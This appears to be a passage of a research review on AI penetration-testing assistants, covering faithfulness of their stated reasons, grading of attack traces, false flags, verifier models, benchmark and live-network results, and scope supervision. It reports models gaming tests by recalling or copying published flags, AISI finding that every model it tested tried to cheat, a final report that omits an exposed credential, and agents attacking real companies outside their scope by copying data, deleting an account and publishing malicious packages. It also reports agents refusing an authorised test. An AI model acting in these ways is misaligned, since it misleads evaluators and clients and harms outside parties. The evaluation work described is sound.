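The most common explanation of an assistant's actions is the sentence or two that the model writes before each tool call. A tester can compare it with the action that follows, but it covers only one step. Even if the explanation for each step is reasonable, the tester may still not know why the assistant spent an hour on one page. *From Features to Actions* (2026) argues that explaining an agent means accounting for its whole sequence of actions and tool calls.

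With a visible task tree, like the original PentestGPT's, the user can see which paths are open and which have failed, but not necessarily why the model preferred one open path to another. *Towards Cybersecurity Superintelligence* (2026) describes a check in PentestGPT that is meant to stop the model from corrupting the tree's structure.

When LuaN1aoAgent gets stuck, it lists hypotheses about other possible attacks before testing any of them. A tester can therefore see which alternatives it listed and check whether the next tool call tests one of them.

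Some assistants link each conclusion to the tool output behind it, as LuaN1aoAgent does in its graph of findings. These links are probably the most useful form of explanation for a tester, who can check whether the output supports the conclusion without relying on the model's account of its reasoning.

### Plausible reasons and actual causes

The reason an assistant gives for a step is plausible if it would justify the step, but faithful only if it actually influenced the choice. Suppose the assistant says it will examine the login page because the scan found a website. If it would have examined the page whatever the scan found, perhaps because the server resembles a challenge in its training data, the reason is plausible but not faithful. A tester who believed that reason would expect the assistant to change course when the evidence changed, and it might not.

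According to *Verify Before You Commit* (2026), experiments have shown that agents' plans and their reasons for using a tool may be after-the-fact justifications. *Mind the GAP* (2026) cites research in which models mentioned a hint in their written reasoning in fewer than 20% of the cases where they had used it. Neither result comes from penetration testing, but an assistant's input is full of possible hints, such as example commands and retrieved documents.

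In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, Wang (2026) distinguished between two questions: whether an agent does what it announces, and whether the announcement follows from its reasoning. The agents played poker, where software can calculate a reasonable action for comparison. Claude Haiku 4.5 acted against its announced decision in 0.7% of cases. A cruder method of extracting its decisions from free text had put the figure at 26%, mostly because it mistook options the model had mentioned and rejected for its decision.

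The reasoning before the announcement was less reliable. In a separate run, Haiku wrote down its estimates, the rule for deciding and then its decision. In 218 of the 653 errors with a complete written record, its estimates were reasonable and its rule was correct, but its decision contradicted the rule. All but one of these decisions were too cautious. When Wang told the model to apply the rule mechanically, such contradictions fell from 13.9% to 6.8% of decisions. They made up only 8% of the errors of another model, DeepSeek-Reasoner, so the problem varies between models.

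If assistants behave similarly, the sentence before a tool call is a good guide to what the assistant will do but a weaker guide to why. Even a decision that follows from the stated reason may have had another cause. To test whether the stated reason mattered, a researcher has to change it and see whether the decision changes.

*Breaking the Chain* (2026) examines whether a model's answer depends on an intermediate structure that is supposed to determine it, such as a completed checklist. Eight models gave answers that did not reliably follow the structures they were given. When the models instead passed the structure to a tool, the mismatch nearly disappeared.

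In the original PentestGPT, the model reads the task tree and then writes the next task, so the tree may not have determined the task. In CheckMate, planning software uses the recorded facts to work out which actions are possible, so that part of the explanation is accurate by design. The language model still chooses among those actions, and the reason it gives for its choice is as doubtful as any other reason a model gives.

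### Evidence from users

Few studies examine how professional testers use an assistant's explanations. The closest evidence comes from students. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) followed 41 participants, 34 of them undergraduates, through a 24-hour capture-the-flag contest with 17 new challenges. Participants could ask a chat assistant for help, and the researchers surveyed them before and after the contest.

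Participants found the assistant's answers clear but often incomplete or hard to act on. Their trust fell during the contest, especially among those who knew more about the subject. They complained of flawed reasoning, invented details and code that didn't work. The advice was evidently unreliable despite being clear, though some participants may also have failed to carry out good advice.

Many participants had planned to work with the assistant step by step, but the 2,299 chat messages show that they increasingly handed it whole tasks under time pressure. Someone who hands over a whole task has less occasion to read the reason for each step. The study did not compare answers with and without explanations, so it can't show whether explanations helped anyone catch a mistake.

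### Grading the whole trace

Grading a complete trace avoids part of the faithfulness problem, because the grader can look at what the assistant did as well as what it wrote about itself. The trace can also help show how the assistant got the right flag, which the flag alone does not. The assistant may have attacked the target, remembered the flag, found a published solution or stumbled on a file that the challenge's designer left exposed.

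Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, graded 1,435 attempts at 240 challenges by six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Their software put each run's steps in order and located the first appearance of the flag. A model then identified the first step that genuinely attacked the target. The trace supported the result if the flag first appeared after that step, in the target's output.

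| How the assistant got the flag | Share of 1,056 flags |
|---|---|
| An attack it had carried out | 72.9% |
| Reasoning that human reviewers accepted | 10.9% |
| Neither | 16.2% |

In one run from the last group, DeepSeek V4 Pro could not download the program it was supposed to examine, but it called the challenge "well-known" and produced the flag anyway. In another, Claude Opus 4.8 could not reach the target, so it found the organizers' published solution and copied the flag. Ordinary scoring would count both runs as successful attacks.

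However, only 17 of the unsupported flags came from memory or outside sources, while 151 came from challenges that exposed the flag directly. Most of the 16.2% therefore reflects flaws in challenge design rather than model dishonesty. The share ranged from 8.6% to 31.0% across sets of challenges.

When Milner and colleagues gave credit only for attacks that the assistant had carried out, every model's score fell by 17.4% to 22.6% (apparently percentage points, since 27.1% of the flags lost credit). This stricter rule somewhat understates what the models can do, because it also withdraws credit for flags that a model legitimately worked out by reasoning.

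A quick scan of the trace is not enough. The researchers tried judging each flag from keywords in the command that produced it. This marked 28.2% of the flags backed by an attack and 29.0% of the unsupported ones as suspicious, so it barely distinguished between them. The same command may be careful analysis in one run and a lucky look at an exposed file in another, depending on what came before.

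The graders were models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. Security researchers re-judged 92 of the results without seeing the models' verdicts. They agreed with 93.5% of the verdicts that an attack was genuine and 86.7% of the verdicts that the trace showed no attack. This agreement is high enough for comparing sets of challenges, but a single verdict could easily be wrong.

Grading can also show where failed runs go wrong. In *Towards Effective Offensive Security LLM Agents*, Shao, Rani and colleagues (2026) had Claude 3.7 Sonnet grade assistants' traces on six qualities by comparing them with an expert's solution. The assistants ran on models from 2025. Failed runs scored about as well as successful ones on reconnaissance and on understanding the weakness, but much worse on exploitation, efficiency and adaptability. This fits Koyalwar's finding that most failed runs had attacked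 the right weakness.

Some models also ranked differently by grade than by number of challenges solved. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved only 24 of 50 challenges, compared with 32 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but its traces earned higher grades because its approach was more systematic. However, the grader had only one expert solution per challenge, so it may have marked down good approaches that the expert hadn't taken.

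### False flags

Manual reading of traces also revealed a more basic error. In the 15-system comparison, assistants sometimes submitted a string that was not the flag and stopped work. Peng and colleagues call this flag hallucination. They list the challenges on which it happened to each system:

| System | Challenges with a false flag (of 22) |
|---|---|
| CHYing | 9 |
| H-Pentest | 6 |
| Tinyctfer | 5 |
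| SickHackShark | 4 |
| CyberStrikeAI | 3 |
| sub-agent-autopt | 1 |

Peng and colleagues write that eight of the 13 specialized systems produced false flags, but their table lists only these six. The table covers runs on DeepSeek-Chat-v3.2, the model in the main comparison. The paper doesn't explain the difference, but the most likely reason is that the total of eight includes CTFSOLVER and XBow-Competition, which submitted false flags when the researchers gave them other models.

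Most false flags came from a model misreading a string. On one challenge, the home page contained an encoded string that decoded to a joke phrase in curly brackets, the usual format for a flag. Several systems submitted it because it could be decoded and matched that format. The paper is inconsistent here too, naming three affected systems in the text and four in the table.

SickHackShark stopped too early on a challenge that required exploiting several weaknesses in sequence. It had completed the difficult part and sent the site test text containing a made-up flag. When the site displayed the text, the assistant mistook the made-up flag for the real one. Comparing the flag with the assistant's own earlier messages would have caught the error.

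In other runs, the harness was at fault. While working on a hard challenge, the model in sub-agent-autopt wrote a placeholder for the flag in its reasoning. The harness searched the model's text for anything in the flag format, found the placeholder and ended the run, although the model had never presented it as the answer. Developers can fix this kind of error by changing the matching rule, but Peng and colleagues consider misread strings difficult to eliminate completely.

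Stronger models still submitted false flags. CTFSOLVER running on Claude Opus 4.6 scored 106 out of 130, the highest of any combination of assistant and model in the study, but it submitted a false flag on the challenge with the joke phrase. XBow-Competition running on GPT-5.2 did the same. These examples don't show whether stronger models make this error less often.

On a practice target, the scoring software has an answer key and rejects an incorrect flag. A client's network has no answer key to expose the mistake when an assistant reports access it never gained, or ends a test early because it wrongly believes it has succeeded. Criminals can also be misled, as happened to an intruder whose AI overstated its results.

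### Separating the actor from the judge

The review of 111 studies found that agents often treat plausible-looking output as proof of success. According to Markovic, the review recommends having something other than the acting model check the effects of each action. A model that misreads a reply while attacking will probably repeat the misreading when it judges the result.

Moutesidis (2026), in *The Model Proposes, the Code Disposes*, measured the effect of having a second model check an assistant's findings. The assistant, running on Claude Sonnet 5, tested OWASP Juice Shop, a deliberately vulnerable online store, in 20 runs. In 10 of them, the second model checked each proposed finding against the recorded evidence before the finding could enter the report, and ordinary code enforced the verdict.

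In the median run, 47.1% of reported findings were true with this stage and 35.3% without it. The improvement is unlikely to be due to chance, but more than half of the findings in a typical checked report were still false.

A second experiment, with 40 runs on two practice targets, separated the effect of the verifying model from that of the fixed rules around it. The precision column gives the median share of reported findings that were true. It covers only Juice Shop because nearly all findings on the other target were true regardless of the setup.

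| Setup | Precision | True findings kept | False findings caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 40.0% | 96.2% | 1.7% |
| Fixed rules only | 31.2% | 100% | 0% |
| Verifying model only | 44.4% | 98.9% | 17.5% |
| Both | 50.0% | 93.8% | 22.6% |

The fixed rules alone caught no false findings. They could limit a finding's severity and record each decision, but judging whether a weakness was real required a model. Each setup was run five times on each target, so the smaller differences in the table may be due to chance.

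Checking also rejects some true findings. The full setup rejected five of 81, and Moutesidis could not show with the planned confidence that it would keep at least 90% of true findings. One of the five was an account takeover. The software had masked part of the evidence to protect sensitive data, so the verifier could no longer find the quotation it required.

The study's own grading was also unreliable in an early trial, because the grader received only a summary of each finding and marked findings false when their proof was stored elsewhere. The version with every safeguard therefore looked like the worst of five, but it looked like the best once the grader could see all the evidence. The later figures depend on a grader from the same model family as the assistant. People have not yet checked its verdicts, so mistakes that both models tend to make could affect the results.

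### What a check can establish

Some checks on a finding are more independent than others. A second model that reads the same tool output can catch a conclusion that doesn't follow from it, but anything misleading in the output may fool that model too. Repeating the test from a fresh session is a stronger check because it can reveal that the result depended on a chance reply or an outdated login. A record that neither the assistant nor the target's replies can alter is stronger still.

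An assistant can quote its evidence accurately and still draw the wrong conclusion. Moutesidis's software requires a recorded reply or quotation for each finding, but he notes that a matching quotation proves only that the citation is genuine. A page may contain the quoted error message but not have the weakness the assistant inferred from it.

Fixed rules for confirming findings have a similar limit. In *Forgeable Confirmation in Automated Computer Security Testing*, Fujiyama and Shamim (2026) found that a target can fool automatic confirmation that relies on data the target writes, and that evidence from a separate channel is harder to fake.

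More effort by the same assistant may not help either. In *ATOBench*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) altered some of a practice site's replies before they reached the assistant, but left the weaknesses and another route to the evidence in place. Across five models, the share of runs that ended in a properly supported finding fell from 45.3% to 40.0% on one task. On another, it fell from 44.0% to zero, even though the assistants took a median of 14 more actions. A long record of tests can therefore look thorough without containing any valid proof.

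Reported findings are much easier to check when the target's weaknesses are already known. *From Controlled to the Wild* (2026) used a model to match findings against a list of a practice target's known weaknesses. GPT-5.4 Mini made about one mistake per run when compared with human verdicts on 50 findings, half of them false. No such list exists for a client's system, so a checker has to establish whether each reported weakness is real.

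Practitioners often check a reported weakness by reproducing the attack. One interviewee in *Software Vulnerability Management in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) described trying each exploit in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the system, and treating it as a false positive if it failed. This rule would wrongly dismiss a weakness that depends on a setting found only on the live system, so a failed attempt is a reason to look again. A successful attempt shows that the attack works under the conditions of the check, but not how much the weakness matters to the owner.

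Checking the reported findings cannot reveal what the assistant missed. In Moutesidis's first experiment, the version with the verifier found a median of only a quarter of the weaknesses on a list of 20 known ones, and that list was incomplete.

### Fifty findings, nine of them wrong

Suppose an assistant reports 50 findings and 82% are valid, a rate that one assistant has achieved in a test:

50 × 0.82 = 41 valid findings

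50 − 41 = 9 invalid findings

A person must still check all 50 to remove the nine, since nothing marks them in advance. At half an hour each, this would take 25 hours.

A verifying model could check the list first. If it performed like Moutesidis's full setup, it would catch 22.6% of the nine invalid findings, or about two. It would also reject about 6% of the 41 valid ones, or two to three. The person would then receive about 45 findings, about seven of them invalid. The share of valid findings would rise only from 82% to about 85%.

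More than half of the rejected findings would be real weaknesses, so the person would have to read the rejections too. A verifier is more useful when most of an assistant's findings are false, because it can then remove more false findings and will wrongly reject fewer valid ones. These rates come from one system on two practice targets, and another verifier might do much better. But when most findings are valid, a verifier has to be very good at recognizing them before anyone can safely discard what it rejects.

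## How well assistants perform in tests

The 82% in that example comes from ARTEMIS, an assistant that researchers tested on a real university network in 2025. Few tests are that realistic. Most published scores come from practice targets, which range from a single website to a simulated company, so the same percentage can mean very different things.

### What each kind of test measures

A capture-the-flag challenge mostly measures whether an assistant can find and exploit one kind of weakness. Before April 2025, no model could complete the expert-level tasks in a set of challenges used by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on them 73% of the time. AISI points out that even these tasks test skills separately, while a real attack may take dozens of steps across several machines.

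On a single practice machine, the assistant usually has to work out which of several programs is vulnerable before it can break in. Counting only complete break-ins hides partial progress. Lovelace and colleagues found that the original PentestGPT completed about half the subtasks on machines it never solved. Rani, Milner and colleagues (2026) object to yes-or-no scoring and to goals that the tester sets in advance. Their test, CyberExplorer, puts 40 vulnerable web services on one machine and lets the assistant choose its targets.

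A test network of several machines, often called a cyber range, tests whether an assistant can use what it finds on one machine to reach the next. AISI's range The Last Ones simulates a 32-step attack on a company network. The attack begins after the intruder has gained a foothold, so the range doesn't measure how well an assistant breaks in from outside. AISI notes that its early ranges had no active defenders or defensive software and didn't penalize an assistant for setting off alerts.

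Researchers can count an assistant's valid findings on a live network, but they can't tell what share of the weaknesses it found, because no complete list exists. They also have to avoid disrupting the people who use the network. AISI avoided this disruption by using a staging copy of its own research platform, where engineers try out changes. AISI reports that its staff and a range of frontier models found several real configuration faults over two weeks. Because people and models worked together, the exercise doesn't show what the models would have found alone.

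### Leaked solutions and leftover traces

A model may search for a published solution during the test, as well as remember one. The security company ProjectDiscovery reports that some open-source models recognized the XBOW web challenges and tried to download the set's public repository instead of attacking the websites. The company's assistant, Neo, had already solved 98 of the 104 challenges, and the company now considers the set largely saturated, with scores too close to the maximum to distinguish between good systems.

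AISI checked five models from OpenAI and Anthropic for cheating on flag-finding tasks, and all five tried to get around the rules, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

A target can also carry traces of an earlier attack. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues at the research organization RAND observed one model saving time and money by building on progress another model had left behind (*AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, 2026). Unless testers reset the target between runs, the later score is too high.

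### The ProjectDiscovery audit

Koyalwar, who works at ProjectDiscovery, read his models' runs to find what their scores didn't show. He started with 60 practice websites from a public set called Argus and discarded six that were broken, leaving 54.

He found that some challenges did not test what their designers intended. Six revealed the flag without any attack, one of them after an ordinary purchase. He doesn't say whether these are the six he discarded. In half of all successes, the model did not use the intended solution. Sometimes it found a different, valid exploit, which counts in its favor. In other cases it took the flag from the testing software.

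In one run, the model had a working attack on the site's database by its sixth turn. At the eleventh, it found an exposed credential and used that to get the flag instead. Its final report described a clean success and never mentioned the credential. The run counts as a success in the test, but the report would have been incomplete in real work, because a client would want to know about an exposed credential whether or not the tester needed it.

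Most of the failures came after the model had identified the right weakness. One model named both the flaw and the technique three times over forty turns but did something else each time. Another read the correct server name in a file and then sent 24 requests in a row to the wrong server. A third worked out the whole attack but failed because of one badly encoded character.

These look like careless mistakes, but Koyalwar is cautious about the cause. A model that fails may be unable to carry out the attack, or it may be able to but have failed in that particular run. He tried to distinguish these cases using two methods of measurement, but their results differed by a factor of about five. His scores are therefore better read as a minimum estimate of what the models can do.

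Four open-weight models together solved 52 of the 54 websites, and a group of Anthropic's closed models together solved 48. The best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, solved 45 by itself and cost $24.09 to run on the whole set. Koyalwar draws no conclusion from the four-website gap between the groups, because changes to his harness changed the results by more than that.

Koyalwar presented this audit at the BSides Las Vegas 2026 security conference. Underhill (2026), in *BSides 2026*, reports the same 54 websites and totals of 52 and 48 for the talk, so the talk and the audit count as one study.

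### The 300-server test

In June 2026, Luo, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University and several partner institutions reported that AI systems could break into up to 69.3% of 300 practice servers (*The Emergence of Autonomous Penetration Capabilities in Large Language Model-Powered AI Systems*). They built ten servers around each of 30 publicly known flaws in open-source software. Half of the servers also ran one program with no known flaw, and the other half ran three.

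Each model received only the server's address and a few common tools, including a port scanner and Metasploit. It succeeded if it opened a command session on the server before reaching a limit, such as 40 minutes or 40 steps.

Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 69.3% on the 150 simpler servers and 68.7% on the other 150. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 68.0% and 66.0%. The weakest of the 19 models, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B from 2024, scored 12.0% and 10.7%. The additional programs made little difference. The average success rate across all 19 models was about 39% on the simpler servers and 36% on the others.

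Each model had three attempts at each server, and one success was enough. The success rate per attempt was therefore lower than the published figure, unless the model succeeded every time on every server it ever broke into. If it succeeded exactly once on each of those servers, the rate per attempt was a third of the published figure:

69.3% ÷ 3 = 23.1%

The true rate lies somewhere between 23.1% and 69.3%. If every attempt on every server had the same independent chance p of success, then

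1 − (1 − p)³ = 0.693, so p ≈ 0.33

or about one attempt in three. Best-of-three scoring suits the question that Luo and colleagues ask, which is how dangerous these systems could be, because an attacker can often try again. Someone who plans to run an assistant once on a client's server needs the rate per attempt.

The test also measures the use of existing exploits more than the discovery of weaknesses. Gemini broke into a server through a flaw that became public three months after the model's training data ended, but it could do this because Metasploit already contained an exploit for the flaw, which the model matched to the scan results. The 300 servers contain only 30 different flaws, so a model that can exploit one flaw may gain as many as ten successes.

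Luo and colleagues attribute most of the strongest models' failures to limited or misused tools rather than to poor reasoning. This fits Deng and colleagues' finding that better tools would fix most failures on short tasks but few on long ones.

Models that scored higher on LiveBench, a benchmark of general ability, also did better on the server test, with a correlation of 0.89 on the simpler servers and 0.83 on the others. *Baselines Before Architecture* (Dhakal, July 2026), a study of coding agents, likewise found that the same harness performs substantially better with newer models. All 19 models in the server test date from 2025 or earlier, so current models would probably score well above 69.3%.

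### A hundred runs on one target

Erdem (2026) notes in *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* that earlier studies typically ran each model one to ten times. Erdem ran four small or older models 100 times each against the same server, which had three vulnerable services. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite exploited all three in 85 runs, Claude Sonnet 4 in 61, GPT-4o-mini in 56, and Qwen2.5-Coder, a small model run locally, in 25.

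The models failed in different ways. Qwen2.5-Coder marked the job as finished too early in 52 runs, and GPT-4o-mini reached its 25-turn limit in 23 runs.

Claude's 39 unsuccessful runs were cut short because Anthropic's service was overloaded and Erdem's harness didn't retry failed requests. The other 61 runs all succeeded, so Claude's score could be given as 61% of all runs or 100% of completed runs. An earlier draft of the paper had classified the errors as Claude refusing to carry out attacks, but Erdem corrected this after reading the full logs.

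His harness also made the task easier. Its instructions listed the phases of the attack and named suitable tools, and its software prompted a model to move on when it repeated itself. The differences between models are too large to be luck, but the models were tested on only one easy target and were given a good deal of guidance.

Six successes in ten runs are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 31% to 83%. Even with 100 runs, the uncertainty is about ten percentage points either way when the success rate is near 50%. The repeat-run check on HexStrike-AI had only three runs per case.

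AISI's researchers found that success rates rise substantially when they lift their limit on how much text a model may process, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The researchers also warn against reading any single benchmark result as a precise measure.

### ARTEMIS on a university network

The most realistic comparison with human testers took place on the computer science network of a large research university. Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, gave ten professionals and seven AI systems student-level accounts and access to about 8,000 machines. The machines were on 12 sections of the network, seven of them open to the internet. Each professional received $2,000 for about ten hours of work.

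Lin and colleagues built ARTEMIS, one of the seven systems. A supervising model divides up the work and writes custom instructions for other agents, up to eight of which ran at once in the study. A separate component tries to reproduce each finding before ARTEMIS submits it. The researchers ran two versions, one of which used GPT-5 throughout. The other, called the mixed version below, rotated among five supervising models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google and used Claude Sonnet 4 for the other agents. Both ran for 16 hours, but only the first ten hours counted.

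Each valid finding earned points for severity, from one for an informational finding to eight for a critical one, plus points for technical complexity. If D is how hard the weakness was to detect and E how hard it was to exploit, the complexity score was

D + E if the tester exploited the weakness

D − 0.2E if the tester only confirmed that it was there

A weakness with D = 2 and E = 8 was thus worth 10 complexity points with an exploit and 0.4 without one.

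| Rank | Participant | Submitted | Valid | Severity | Complexity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Professional | 13 | 13 | 44 | 67.4 | 111.4 |
| 2 | ARTEMIS, mixed | 11 | 9 | 54 | 41.2 | 95.2 |
| 3 | Professional | 8 | 8 | 45 | 45.0 | 90.0 |
| 4 | Professional | 13 | 13 | 64 | 21.8 | 85.8 |
| 7 | ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 11 | 6 | 29 | 24.2 | 53.2 |
| 11 | Codex, GPT-5 | 7 | 4 | 26 | 12.6 | 38.6 |
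| 14 | CyAgent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 7 | 4 | 13 | 10.6 | 23.6 |
| 15 | CyAgent, GPT-5 | 5 | 4 | 12 | 7.4 | 19.4 |

The mixed version of ARTEMIS beat nine of the ten professionals. Its rank depends somewhat on the scoring, which favors complex exploits over the easy but serious weaknesses that take priority in a normal test. The professional in fourth place had four more valid findings than ARTEMIS and a higher severity score. ARTEMIS would still have ranked second on severity alone, and third on either complexity or the number of valid findings. The winner had a small advantage from studying the public part of the network before the official start.

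The other AI systems did much worse. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, stopped within 20 minutes and CyAgent within two hours, and both reported mainly what a scanner would find. Claude Code and MAPTA refused the task. Incalmo had succeeded in practice environments, but here it got stuck in early reconnaissance and found nothing.

Capture-the-flag scores would not have predicted these differences. On Cybench, a set of such challenges, GPT-5 solved 48.6% with ARTEMIS and 45.9% with CyAgent, a gap that Lin and colleagues attribute to chance. On the university network, GPT-5 scored 53.2 points with ARTEMIS and 19.4 with CyAgent. ARTEMIS mainly helps a model keep working for hours and follow up many leads, which a short challenge doesn't require.

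Lin and colleagues compare ARTEMIS at $18 an hour with a professional tester at $60, but the $18 is for the GPT-5 version, which came seventh. The version that came second cost $59 an hour. Over the ten hours that counted, it cost about $66 per valid finding, compared with about $30 for the GPT-5 version. The ARTEMIS figures cover only the models' fees, not the labor of watching the agents and checking invalid findings. The tester's $60 comes from an average salary, and a client would normally pay more than that.

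**False positives.** Of the professionals' 71 submissions, 69 were valid. The two ARTEMIS versions submitted 22 findings, of which 15 were valid, even though a component had tried to reproduce each one. ARTEMIS once reported that it had logged in with a default password because the server replied with a code meaning "OK". The server had sent it back to the login page, which a person using a browser would have noticed at once. One version's 82% rate of valid findings is based on only 11 submissions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 52% to 95%.

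**Graphical interfaces.** Eight of the ten professionals found they could take control of a Windows machine through a remote-access page that had no password. ARTEMIS, which couldn't operate a graphical page, looked up known flaws in the remote-access software, reported some minor misconfigurations and moved on. Working in text helped it with an old server whose encryption was so outdated that modern browsers wouldn't open its management page. The professionals gave up on that server, but both versions of ARTEMIS got in from the command line.

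The researchers then gave the GPT-5 version of ARTEMIS hints to test whether it could find four weaknesses that ARTEMIS had missed. The hints came at five levels of detail, with up to two hours for each. It found all four weaknesses at least once, so the researchers concluded that it struggled mainly to notice weaknesses rather than to exploit them. Koyalwar found the reverse on his practice websites, probably because one small site has far fewer places to look than 8,000 machines do. The hint results were also erratic, as ARTEMIS found one of the weaknesses with detailed hints and with slight ones, but not with those in between.

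One of the researchers watched each AI system throughout and could stop it by ending its process, shutting down its machine or cutting its connection. A member of the university's IT staff also monitored the network. The rules prohibited destructive actions, and the researchers saw no participant, human or AI, break the rules or leave the permitted scope. The university fixed every reported weakness before the paper came out.

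The same precautions made the test less realistic. The IT staff knew about it and approved suspicious activity that they would normally have blocked. The test was also short, at ten hours, while most penetration tests last one to two weeks. Each version of ARTEMIS ran only once, and a second run could have placed either version several ranks higher or lower.

### Five minutes and an hour

SC Media covered a comparison in which a person found in about five minutes what an agent had missed in an hour and about 500 tool calls. The comparison comes from *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges*, which the AI security company Irregular wrote with the cloud security company Wiz. Wiz published the same text under the title *AI Agents vs Humans*.

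In a real security incident, Wiz's monitoring software noticed unusual activity on a customer's cloud server, but the server's public address showed only an empty error page. The investigators gave an AI agent three directories that an earlier search had found. The agent kept trying sophisticated attacks on those directories and found nothing. The human investigator searched for other pages, using a list of 350,000 possible names, and found a management page that still had its default password.

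The person had advantages that the times don't show. The agent's three directories came from a list of about 60,000 names, while the person searched with a list almost six times as long. The person had also watched the agent fail and knew where not to look. Irregular acknowledges that the starting information probably narrowed the agent's search. A fairer test would have given both the same list and the same starting point. Still, the agent never widened its search, though it could have done so at any time during the hour.

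In the same report, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro solved the same nine of ten challenges modeled on real incidents. On three of those nine, the models succeeded in only 30% to 60% of runs. Irregular counts these three as solved because a run costs about $2 and four or five runs will probably produce the flag. At a 30% success rate, five independent runs would succeed at least once about 83% of the time.

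The agents solved fewer challenges when the researchers gave them the whole domain instead of one website at a time, and each success cost 2 to 2.5 times as much. They jumped from site to site and seldom followed a promising lead to the end. Real penetration tests are usually closer to this broad search than to a single challenge. Irregular describes its results as a snapshot of mid-to-late 2025 and notes that later models performed better.

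### The models of autumn 2026

Results on simulated networks have improved especially fast. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete one such network, The Last Ones. By May, according to AISI, a newer version had completed it in six of ten attempts and a second network, Cooling Tower, in three of ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts.

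AISI then built harder ranges with advice from the NCSC. The hardest, Zero Energy, simulates the network of a company that produces sensitive commercial research, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). It has stronger security controls than The Last Ones, and its designers did not deliberately build an attack route into it.

Two OpenAI models solved Zero Energy in every completed run, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 1, 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 runs and that an unrelated technical fault stopped its twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing.

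A model with a true success rate of 78% has about a 5% chance of succeeding twelve times in a row, so twelve straight successes don't prove that a model always succeeds. The contrast with GPT-5.6 Sol is still far too large to be due to chance.

AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against cyberattacks, so the public versions might refuse some of the same steps. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The error makes the range's difficulty harder to judge. Even so, the NCSC told organizations to reassess their resilience now, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

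These results make much of the older evidence that assistants cannot sustain a long attack out of date. As recently as February 2026, PentestGPT v2 stood out for taking over four of the five machines on a practice network. The new models also succeed far more consistently than Mythos Preview did in May, and on a harder range.

Short challenges are now much less useful for measuring the best models. In a 2025 study at RAND, people who had chatbots and eight hours almost never solved the harder capture-the-flag challenges. When Sperisen and colleagues gave the same challenges to Claude Code, running on Claude Sonnet and Opus 4.6, it solved each in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. They recommend tests with active defenders who can detect an attack and respond.

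The newer models may still have other limits that a range doesn't test. An assistant on a range has to find only one route to a goal, while a client pays for an accurate and reasonably complete list of weaknesses. In the test by Dahiya and colleagues, general-purpose models from earlier in 2026 missed most of the known weaknesses when they had no written procedure. A successful break-in on Zero Energy says little about how well the newer models would do on that task, or how many of their findings would be false.

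Realistic tests can also harm outsiders. In July 2026, AISI gave agents access to the open internet during a routine test, and some of them acted against real people and organizations, according to its *Incident Report*. The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests. By October it had restricted internet access, added real-time monitoring and resumed most of its testing, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

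## Human supervision and staying within the authorized scope

AISI could protect outsiders by restricting its agents' internet access. A penetration tester can't restrict access as much, because the assistant has to reach a client's live systems, often over the internet, where it can also reach other people's systems. Keeping it within the owner's permission depends on what people decide before, during and after the test.

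### What people have to decide

Before the test, the testers and the system's owner agree on the scope. NIST recommends listing permitted and forbidden addresses, but an assistant also needs limits on accounts and actions. These limits should cover whether it may log in with an employee's password if it finds one, whether it may change or delete records, and how many passwords it may try on one account. NIST's guide predates language models that can run tools, so the testers have to decide for themselves how often a person should approve the model's actions. They also need conditions for stopping, such as a server that no longer responds or a sign that a machine belongs to someone else.

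During the test, someone has to approve risky actions, watch for those conditions and be able to stop the assistant immediately, as the researchers who ran ARTEMIS could. Afterwards, people check the findings, undo the assistant's changes and tell the owner which passwords it saw.

Rapid7's *Formalizing Red Teaming Offensive Methodology as a Multi-Agent AI Architecture* (2026) describes how the security company divides the work between AI agents and people. The agents map the target, review code, run tests and write reports. People set the scope, choose which attack paths matter to the business, judge whether a weakness is exploitable in practice and decide when a finding is serious enough to escalate. The software splits the scope into small parts and tracks each one, so a tester can see which areas the agents have covered. Rapid7 gives no figures for errors or staff time, so its account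 doesn't show how well this approach works.

### Tests that reached real systems

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes four cases in which the company's Claude models broke into real outside systems during capture-the-flag tests. The same partner built all four tests, and an earlier Anthropic disclosure, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), names it as Irregular. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The models also ran without the safeguards against cyberattacks that Anthropic puts on its public versions.

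| Model | What it did outside the test | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional target, copied user data and deleted an account | The company's system stopped responding |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package and used a security company's leaked credentials | The session timed out |
| An internal research model | Broke into an unrelated company's systems | The model recognized a real company and stopped |
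| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Took administrator access to an outside machine and read one person's personal information | The model used up its token budget |

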